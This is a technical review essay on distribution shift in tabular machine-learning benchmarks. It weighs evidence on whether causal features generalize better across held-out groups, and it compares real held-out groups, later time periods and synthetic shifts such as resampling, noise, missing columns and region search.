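The theory behind this makes a precise claim. Suppose the inputs include every direct cause of the outcome, and the held-out group may differ in its inputs in any way at all, as long as the causes still produce the outcome by the same process. The model that uses only the causes then has the lowest worst-case error:

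f_causal = the f that minimizes max_Q err_Q(f)

where Q ranges over all the groups that could arise in this way. This guarantee covers the worst possible group. On a group that differs only mildly from the training groups, a model that also uses symptoms may make fewer mistakes.

In 2024, Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They consulted research on each subject and sorted the features into overlapping sets:

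- **Causal features** almost certainly affect the outcome, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for. In the diabetes task these are education, former smoking, sex and marital status.
- **Arguably causal features** include the causal ones and any others that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. Obesity, for example, can lead to diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.
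- **Anti-causal features** are effects of the outcome, such as heart disease in the diabetes task.

They trained a range of models on each feature set, including boosted trees, neural networks and robustness methods, and compared them with models that used every feature. In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature had the best ID and OOD accuracy, allowing for statistical error. They also had a significantly smaller shift gap than the causal-only models in seven tasks. The causal-only models had the smaller gap only on intensive-care mortality, where they predicted the majority label.

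Five tasks had anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome, and adding them to the causal features improved OOD accuracy in all five. Training methods based on causal ideas, such as IRM, did no better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could use them. Algorithms meant to discover causes from the data usually found none.

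The comparison is less informative for some tasks than the 16-out-of-16 result suggests. In seven tasks, the causal-only models mostly predicted the majority label. For the intensive-care tasks, the causal set had only five of the 7,491 features. These models did badly because they had too little information, so their results don't show whether patterns learned from causal features would carry over to the held-out groups. Predicting the majority label also tends to widen the gap, which may explain the larger gaps for some causal-only models. However, Nastl and Hardt report that their findings hold for balanced accuracy, which removes the direct effect of the base rate.

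The arguably causal set has the opposite problem of being almost the same as the full set. It contains 39 of the 40 features for sepsis and 42 of the 46 for hospital readmission, so its gap was unsurprisingly indistinguishable from the full set's in 15 of the 16 tasks.

Mistakes in sorting the features are unlikely to explain the overall result. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, and almost none did significantly better on the held-out group than the full set. The exceptions were all in the tutoring task, and all of them left out the skill that a question tests, even though that skill is clearly a cause of whether a pupil answers correctly.

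They suggest a simple explanation for why using all the features works well. If groups differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best prediction for each kind is the same in every group, so a model that comes close to it on the training groups will also do well on the others. This can't be the whole explanation, because it assumes there is no Y|X shift, which Liu and colleagues found accounted for most of the large drops in performance between states.

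### Do these splits test for spurious correlations?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation for results like these. They argue that many benchmarks cannot show the benefit of avoiding spurious correlations, associations that hold in the training data but are unstable elsewhere. The sign of such a benchmark is "accuracy on the line", a strong positive correlation between models' ID and OOD accuracy.

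In an invented example, one column is a cause of the outcome, and predictions based on it are right for 75% of people in every group. Another column is a shortcut, and predictions based on it are right for 85% of people in the training groups. One model uses only the causal column, a second uses the shortcut for a random half of people and the causal column for the rest, and a third uses only the shortcut.

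| People for whom the model follows the shortcut | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy if the shortcut is right for 80% | OOD accuracy if the shortcut is right for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 80% | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| All | 85% | 80% | 60% |

If the shortcut is right for 80% of the held-out group, it is less reliable than before but still predicts better than the causal column. The model with the highest ID accuracy then also has the highest OOD accuracy, and removing the shortcut would lower OOD accuracy. If the shortcut is right for only 60%, the causal column predicts better and the model ranking reverses. A method can improve OOD accuracy by ignoring the shortcut only in this second case.

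Salaudeen's earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the condition similarly: the non-causal correlations must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the held-out data. Salaudeen and colleagues checked leading benchmarks and found that most showed accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that disrupt the usual associations.

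Results from clinical data suggest that domain generalization methods may help only when the shift between training and test data is severe. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) finds that they clearly outperform ordinary training only when researchers add an extremely strong spurious correlation and then reverse it in the test data. Even then, they do much worse than a model that ignores the correlation would.

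Nastl and Hardt's practical finding still holds. Someone who has to predict outcomes for the held-out groups in these 16 tasks should still use all the features. But this argument limits the broader conclusion that causal features don't help models generalize. If the shortcuts in these data remained useful in the held-out groups, a model that ignored them could not have outperformed one that used them. Nastl and Hardt accept much of this. They write that their results don't contradict the theory but show that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data, and they ask its supporters to produce real datasets where causal methods succeed.

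It is also unclear whether the TableShift splits fail Salaudeen and colleagues' test. The correlation of 0.81 pools different tasks, so it can't show whether accuracy is on the line for any one split. A weak correlation wouldn't prove that a split is suitable either. In the voting task, the weak correlation is probably due to chance. In the home-equity task, the models with the highest ID accuracy do badly on the held-out group because they predict a constant, not because they rely on a spurious feature.

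Accuracy on the line can also hide failures for part of a held-out group. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the OOD sets of widely used benchmarks for subsets in which higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the OOD examples. Such a search can find some reversals by chance, so researchers should check them on new models. The same search would be worth trying on TableShift's mixed groups, such as everyone who isn't non-Hispanic white.

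*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) responds to Nastl and Hardt by re-examining the income, public insurance and voting tasks, where models using only causal features had fallen furthest behind models using all features. In Nastl and Hardt's published plots of concept shift for each feature, many of the features with the largest shifts were ones they had labelled causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task. Many of the non-causal features barely shifted.

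Machlanski and colleagues infer that the theory's assumptions didn't hold, because either the labels were wrong or unrecorded factors were affecting the outcome. When they simulated data in which the effect of the non-causal features changed sign between training and testing, the causal-only model performed best.

Their point about unrecorded factors is persuasive, because a survey rarely records every cause of an outcome. The evidence from the plots is weaker. Two of their examples from the public insurance task are questions about difficulty with memory and with sight, and the held-out group in that task is people with disabilities. The training data therefore includes almost no one who reports such difficulties, so it can't show whether these features have the same effect in both groups. A single feature's relation to the outcome can also change because other causes have become more or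 less common, even if the same process produces the outcome.

Accepting a benchmark only when shortcuts fail on it can also be circular. Researchers will learn which methods avoid shortcuts, but not how often shortcuts fail in practice. Ordinary held-out groups are better for estimating how often they fail, as long as researchers don't choose groups because models lose accuracy on them.

### How far the rankings generalize

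Rankings of methods can change substantially from one benchmark to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares methods on several image benchmarks by their accuracy on the worst-performing group. Results on two of the most popular benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA, are only mildly correlated, and methods that do better on Waterbirds tend to do worse on another benchmark, NICO++.

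TableShift has one split per task, so it can't show how much a ranking depends on the choice of held-out group. Gardner and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with other random seeds, using five models and three tasks. The new seeds changed the starting weights, the search for settings and the order of the training rows, but not the division into training and test sets. The confidence intervals overlapped for all but four of the 90 accuracies. This is good evidence that randomness in training matters little, but it doesn't show whether the same model would come first if the researchers held out the Midwest instead of the South.

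The 15 tasks aren't independent. Four come from the American Community Survey, two from BRFSS and two from the same Boston hospital, so there are only ten sources of data. A model that suits the format of the American Community Survey data can gain an advantage on four tasks at once.

CatBoost is more accurate than LightGBM on the held-out group in nine tasks and less accurate in three, and the two tie to the nearest tenth of a point in the other three. But six of CatBoost's nine wins come from two sources, the census survey and the Boston hospital. If we count each source once, CatBoost leads in five and LightGBM in three, and two equally good models could easily differ that much by chance.

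## How held-out groups compare with synthetic shifts

When a model does badly on a held-out group, the researcher has to work out afterwards how that group differs from the training groups. With a synthetic shift, the researcher creates the difference and knows what it is. Researchers usually create one by resampling rows, altering values, removing columns or generating whole datasets. Some of these methods change more than their designers intend.

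### Resampling rows

Y|X shift dominated nearly all the natural shifts in WhyShift, so Liu and colleagues added one synthetic covariate shift for comparison. They split the Californians in the income task at age 25. The source data contained 80% younger and 20% older people, and the target data reversed those proportions. Because everyone came from the same state, the mix of ages was the only deliberate difference. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and DISDE attributed none of the drop to Y|X shift.

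We can also work out how much worse the model does on older people. If its accuracy is a_young on the younger group and a_old on the older one,

shift gap = (0.2 × a_young + 0.8 × a_old) − (0.8 × a_young + 0.2 × a_old) = 0.6 × (a_old − a_young)

A gap of −11.2 points means the model is about 19 points less accurate on the older group. One likely reason is that few people under 25 earn more than $50,000, so predicting "no" is nearly always right for them. Shifting the age distribution therefore also shifts the base rate, and some of the drop may reflect a harder group rather than a failure to generalize. Resampling on one column changes everything that varies with that column, as holding out a real group does.

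Source and target accuracy were closely related on this synthetic shift, with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.04 to 0.75 on the six natural shifts. Liu and colleagues conclude that the relationship is strong when covariate shift dominates. The natural shift from 2010 to 2017 fits this conclusion, since it had the smallest Y|X share and the highest R², 0.75. The other five show no steady pattern. The taxi shift was entirely Y|X shift and had an R² of 0.51, while the accident shift was 60% Y|X shift and had an R² of 0.04.

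Researchers can also resample on the outcome. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 patients in a test set return to hospital. If we keep all 600 who didn't return and a random 150 of those who did, the base rate falls from 40% to 20%. This raises the accuracy of any model that recognises negative cases better than positive ones.

Because the selection within each class is random, this is strict label shift, and it also changes p(y|x). Patients who originally had a 50% chance of returning have about a 27% chance in the remaining data.

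*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* creates a harsher synthetic shift in hospital data by removing rows so that the outcome's frequency differs between men and women. A model can then learn to use a patient's sex as a shortcut to predicting the outcome. The study found that domain generalization methods could not produce fairer models than ordinary training without losing overall performance.

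### Adding noise and removing columns

Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, tested a method that builds new columns from existing ones, guided by an estimate of which columns cause the outcome. They added random noise to the inputs in two ways:

x′ = x × (1 + γε)  or  x′ = x + γσε

Here ε is a random draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, σ is the column's standard deviation, and γ is the strength, set to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. If a blood-pressure column has a standard deviation of 20, the second formula with γ = 0.5 adds errors with a standard deviation of 10.

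Malarkkan and colleagues describe these as covariate shifts that preserve the causes of the outcome. That is true of patients' actual blood pressure, but the model receives only the noisy reading. If blood pressure follows a bell curve and risk rises with it in a straight line, risk rises only 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 80% as steeply with the noisy reading. The noise therefore changes the relation between the recorded input and the outcome, so this is also a Y|X shift. Adding such noise is a good way to simulate a clinic with less accurate equipment, but not one with different patients.

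Removing columns simulates a site that doesn't collect some of the information. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) removed columns from only the test rows of 12 datasets. They filled each gap with the column's training average or most common category, because most models need a value in every column. On the yes-or-no tasks, LightGBM lost an average of 6.5% of its accuracy when 20% of the columns were missing, 19.2% when 40% were missing and 35.3% when all were missing. A single held-out group can't show how accuracy changes as the shift grows. Models also tended to lose more accuracy when the missing columns were more strongly correlated with the target.

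Once every value is an average, all the rows are identical, and a model that treats identical rows alike must give them all the same answer. Its accuracy then depends only on how common that answer is. Differences between models in the figure for all the columns therefore come from their original accuracy and from the answer each happens to give for an average row.

A small loss can also mean that a model performed poorly to begin with. NODE, the neural network that did relatively well on hospital readmission in TableShift, lost only 0.9% with 20% of the columns missing, but it ranked 22nd out of 24 models when every column was present. To find out how well models could still do, Cheng and colleagues also trained models on the altered data. These consistently did better than the original models, so some of the loss came from the original models' failure to adapt, not from the missing information.

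### Generating data from a causal model

Researchers have the most control when the data are entirely artificial. They can generate rows from a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that calculates each variable from its causes plus random noise, then change one equation and generate more.

Suppose smoking raises a disease score by 1.0 in 2020, 0.8 in 2021 and 0.6 in 2022. A model that pools those years will estimate an effect of about 0.8. If the trend continues, the effect in 2023 will be 0.4, which the model could predict only by extrapolating the trend.

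Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, used this idea to train a version of TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, to detect such trends. They generated about 30.7 million datasets from random causal models. For each dataset, a second causal model took the date as input and calculated how the strength of a few links should change. The same kind of change could produce covariate shift, label shift, Y|X shift or a mixture, depending on which variables served as inputs and which as the target. Helli and colleagues acknowledge that many real datasets don't change the way their second model assumes.

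### Searching for the hardest region

In all these methods, the researcher decides what to change, but *Rethinking GA²Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) uses a search algorithm instead. The paper tests whether a model built from smooth curves performs better than a tree model on combinations of inputs missing from the training data.

Their model, CoGA²M, adds together a curve for each column and a surface for each pair of columns:

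prediction = Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

The curves and surfaces are made from splines, which are short segments joined end to end. The researchers compared the model with LightGBM, using datasets that had a numeric target and only numeric inputs. They created each shift as follows:

1. Choose a connected region in the interior of the data, so that training rows surround it.
2. Use the rows inside the region as the test set. Of the remaining rows, use 90% for training and 10% for validation.
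3. Train a simple model on the training rows and measure its R² inside the region. A negative R² means that the model does worse than always predicting the region's average.
4. Use an evolutionary algorithm to vary the region, trying 20 candidates at a time and favouring those with a lower R². Save the region each time R² drops.
5. Stop after 20 saved regions or 300 rounds. Run the whole search five times and keep the regions in the lowest third of the R² range.
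6. Train CoGA²M and LightGBM on the rows outside each of these regions and test them inside it.

The simple model was usually a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts the average outcome of the most similar training rows. For some datasets it was a support-vector model, which fits a smoother function. Whether a row falls inside the region depends only on its inputs, so the true p(y|x) stays the same.

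On the "wind" dataset, R² fell from 0.81 to 0.57 for CoGA²M and from 0.78 to 0.42 for LightGBM. Across 22 datasets, CoGA²M's R² fell by an average of 0.247 less than LightGBM's (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.49). A t-test gave p = 0.023, and a bootstrap test that resampled the datasets gave p = 0.006. CoGA²M's R² fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 datasets.

This advantage plausibly comes from how the models handle combinations missing from the training data. Suppose the training data include large new houses and small old houses, but no large old ones. An additive model such as CoGA²M can combine the estimated effects of size and age, while a decision tree has to reuse the average price from a neighbouring group of houses. The missing combination is new to both models, but CoGA²M was trained on the whole range of each column.

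### How well the result holds up

Two datasets, laptop prices and one called "treasury", account for 62% of the summed difference between the models. Without them, the average advantage falls from 0.247 to 0.103, and the t-test gives p of about 0.05. The median advantage over all 22 datasets, 0.12, is a better guide to the typical case.

It is also unclear which datasets belong in the comparison. Dimitriadis and colleagues started with 40 and excluded those where neither model had an R² above 0 in the carved regions, those where both stayed above 0.9, and those where neither reached 0.5 on an ordinary split. The counts in their text are 13, 3 and 6, with two datasets in more than one category, which leaves 20 datasets, not 22. Their results table lists 12, 3 and 6, with three overlaps, which does leave 22.

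The average should not include the laptop prices dataset. In the carved regions, CoGA²M's R² on that dataset was −0.01 and LightGBM's was −2.36, so the first rule excludes it. Across the other 21 datasets, CoGA²M's average advantage is 0.158 (p ≈ 0.03), which is still statistically significant but over a third smaller.

A bigger concern is that the researchers excluded datasets after seeing how the models did on them. LightGBM had the smaller loss on 12 of the 18 excluded datasets. Over all 40 datasets, CoGA²M did better on 24 and LightGBM on 16. If the two models were equally robust, CoGA²M would still do better on at least 24 about 13% of the time. Some of the exclusions make sense, since testing a model on carved-out rows reveals little if it can't predict ordinary ones. But the first rule also removed CoGA²M's worst failures. Its R² was −111 on "cpu-act" and −232 on "cpu-small", while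 LightGBM's was about −5.7 and −5.5. Both models failed, but a user would much prefer LightGBM's smaller errors. A smooth curve can reach extreme values where it has no training data, while a tree reuses values it learned from real rows.

The choice of regions may also favour CoGA²M. Nearest-neighbour models and trees both predict by averaging similar training rows, so trees will tend to fail in regions chosen because nearest-neighbour models fail there. TableShift has the same problem because it selects splits on which LightGBM and XGBoost do badly. Dimitriadis and colleagues preferred nearest-neighbour regions because they expected them to bias the comparison least. Yet CoGA²M's average advantage was 0.31 on the 16 datasets with nearest-neighbour regions and 0.07 on the six with support-vector regions. Six datasets are too few to settle this, and repeating the search with a spline model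 choosing the regions would help.

R² also depends on how much the outcomes vary. If a model's typical error is 10 and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 50, R² is 1 − 10²/50² = 0.96. Where the standard deviation is 12, the same typical error gives an R² of only 0.31. The search could therefore lower R² by finding regions where outcomes hardly vary, even if predictions there are no less accurate. Comparing the size of the errors as well would show how often this happened.

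There is still fairly good evidence that splines often fill gaps inside the data better than LightGBM does, but this doesn't show that they would do better on TableShift's held-out groups. The hypertension split removes everyone above a certain body-mass index from the training data, so the held-out group lies beyond the edge of that data rather than in a gap within it. If body-mass index is an input, an additive model has no data to fit that part of its curve and loses the advantage it had with the houses.

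### Known causes and real differences

Another natural option is to train on earlier data and test on later data. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) did this with eight industrial datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, insurance and delivery times, and also split the same data at random for comparison. XGBoost did 2.02% better than a simple neural network on the random splits, but only 0.91% better on the splits by time. TabR, a neural network that looks up similar training rows, went from 0.6% ahead of the simple network to 2.8% behind it, mostly because of one weather dataset.

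Splitting by time gives researchers less freedom to choose a hard case because the order of the rows is fixed, though they still pick the datasets and the cut-off date. Rubachev and colleagues count eight TableShift datasets with the dates needed for such a split, so the benchmark could have included splits by time.

The table compares the three approaches.

| | Synthetic shift | Held-out group | Later period |
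|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cause known? | Yes, though it can have side effects | No, because many things differ at once | No, because many things change over time |
| Can its strength be varied? | Yes | Only by choosing another group or cut-off | Partly, by testing further ahead |
| Can it be repeated? | As often as needed | Once for each available group | Once for each available period |
| Does it occur in the world? | Not necessarily | The group is real, but its complete absence from training may not be | Yes |
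| Does p(y\|x) change? | Not when resampling on a recorded input or carving out a region; usually with label resampling, noise or missing columns | Often, by an unknown amount | Possibly |
| Who chooses the hard cases? | The researcher or a search algorithm | The researcher, sometimes after seeing the results | Mostly the calendar |

If a method does well on a synthetic shift, we know what kind of shift it can handle but not how often that shift occurs in practice. Testing on a held-out group shows whether the method helps with one real difference, but when it does, we still don't know which part of that difference it handled.

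### Whether conclusions carry over

A few studies have tested the same methods on both kinds of shift. Malarkkan and colleagues compared CAFE with GRFG, which also builds new columns but doesn't use an estimate of their causes. Depending on the strength of the noise added to the inputs, CAFE's performance fell by 4% to 22% and GRFG's by 12% to 59%. GRFG's losses were therefore about 2.5 to 3 times as large as CAFE's, slightly less than the three to four times that the researchers describe.

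They then used Folktables to test real shifts. For income, they trained models on California data and tested them on Ohio data, and also trained on 2014 data and tested on 2018 data. For employment, they trained on California data and tested on Texas data. The F1 score fell by 5% to 9% with CAFE's columns and by 22% to 51% with GRFG's. The two methods ranked in the same order on these shifts as on the synthetic ones.

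The real shifts also showed that the columns GRFG added were doing harm. With only the original columns, the F1 score fell by only 13% to 18%. GRFG's final scores were lower than those of the original columns in all three cases, although the paper's text mentions only two. The synthetic noise experiment couldn't show this harm because it left out the original columns.

In another synthetic test, Malarkkan and colleagues changed how strongly the causes affected the outcome. CAFE kept its advantage for changes of strength 0.1 and 0.3 but lost it at 0.5. They did not measure the Y|X shift between California and Texas or Ohio, so it isn't clear where the real shifts fall on this scale. Three real shifts, reported without standard errors, are also too few to show that the advantage is general.

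For Drift-Resilient TabPFN, the direction of the result carried over but most of its size did not. Helli and colleagues tested it on later periods in eight synthetic datasets and ten real ones:

| | Best other method | Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, synthetic data | 66.5% | 75.4% | 8.9 points |
| Accuracy, real data | 71.2% | 73.6% | 2.4 points |
| ROC-AUC, synthetic data | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.095 |
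| ROC-AUC, real data | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.002 |

On real data, Helli and colleagues' method ranked people by risk about as well as the best alternative. They suggest, reasonably, that the synthetic datasets had stronger shifts and that real changes are more complicated and harder to project into the future. The method's design also matters, because it targets gradual changes in cause and effect, which synthetic datasets can include without other kinds of change.

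*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* gives the clearest example of a conclusion that doesn't carry over between synthetic shifts and held-out groups. It compares ordinary training with seven specialised methods on intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites. On the unaltered X-rays, the specialised methods had no consistent advantage.

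The study then adds an artificial column to the intensive-care records. The column copies the outcome, but with some values flipped at a rate that differs by region. In the most extreme version, the column is right for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three training regions, but for 10% in the test region. A model that copied the column would be 90% accurate in training, if the training regions were the same size, and 10% accurate in the test region. In the mildest version, the column is right for 60%, 50% and 40% of patients in the training regions, so it does little to help a model predict the outcome.

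The specialised methods clearly helped only when the false clue was extremely strong and then reversed. Few hospital records contain a column that is right 90% of the time in one region and only 10% in another. The synthetic test is still useful because it shows that the methods can work and roughly how severe a shift has to be before they do. But a developer who saw only that test would expect an improvement that the methods did not deliver on the real X-rays.

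These studies suggest using synthetic shifts to find out why a method works and real groups to measure how much it helps. The size of an improvement on synthetic data doesn't reliably predict its size on other data.

### Combining the two

A researcher can also start with a real held-out group and remove its differences one at a time. The model stays fixed, and only the weights on the held-out test rows change:

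1. Measure the ordinary shift gap.
2. Weight the held-out rows by outcome, so that their base rate matches that of the training groups, and measure the gap again.
3. Weight the rows by their inputs as well, so that the mix of inputs also matches, and measure the gap a third time.

In this invented example, the model uses only age and predicts illness only for old people. Compared with the training groups, the held-out group has more middle-aged and old people, and its middle-aged people are more often ill.

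| | Young | Middle-aged | Old | Base rate | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training groups | 50% (10% ill) | 40% (30% ill) | 10% (70% ill) | 24% | 80.0% | |
| Held-out group | 20% (10% ill) | 60% (40% ill) | 20% (70% ill) | 40% | 68.0% | −12.0 |
| Base rate matched | 24% (5% ill) | 60% (24% ill) | 16% (53% ill) | 24% | 76.8% | −3.2 |
| Base rate and ages matched | 50% (8% ill) | 40% (34% ill) | 10% (64% ill) | 24% | 78.9% | −1.1 |

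Matching the base rate of illness removes 8.8 points of the 12-point drop, and also matching the ages removes another 2.1. The remaining 1.1 points come from a difference in how illness is spread across the ages.

The third step has to adjust both sets of weights together. If we matched the ages after the base rate without correcting the base rate again, it would fall to 17%, and the held-out group would appear to be three points easier than the training groups. To avoid this, each row's weight is the product of two factors:

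weight(x, y) = a(x) × b(y)

An algorithm can adjust the two factors in turn until the ages and the base rate both match. With more than a few columns, it would have to estimate a(x) with a domain classifier, as DISDE does.

If the groups differed only by covariate shift, label shift or a sequence of the two, this procedure would make the weighted held-out group identical to the training population, and the final gap would be zero. Any remaining gap is therefore evidence of some other change in p(y|x), as long as the groups overlap and the weights are accurate.

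A final gap of zero doesn't rule out a Y|X shift. If an unrecorded difference in diet multiplied the odds of illness by the same amount at every age, b(y) would remove its effect completely. Errors and extra correct predictions can also cancel out, as in the hypertension example.

The order of matching affects how much of the drop each step removes, but not the gap that remains. If we matched the ages first, that step would remove 8 points and matching the base rate would then remove 2.9, still leaving a gap of 1.1 points. Researchers should therefore report results for both orders.

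The same method can reintroduce a difference gradually, which a held-out group alone doesn't allow. In the example, raising the base rate from 24% to 32% and then 40%, without matching the ages, lowers accuracy from 76.8% to 72.4% and then 68.0%. TableShift's food stamps task would be a good way to try this on real data, because a researcher could hold out each of its ten regions in turn and check whether the same step closes most of the gap in every region.
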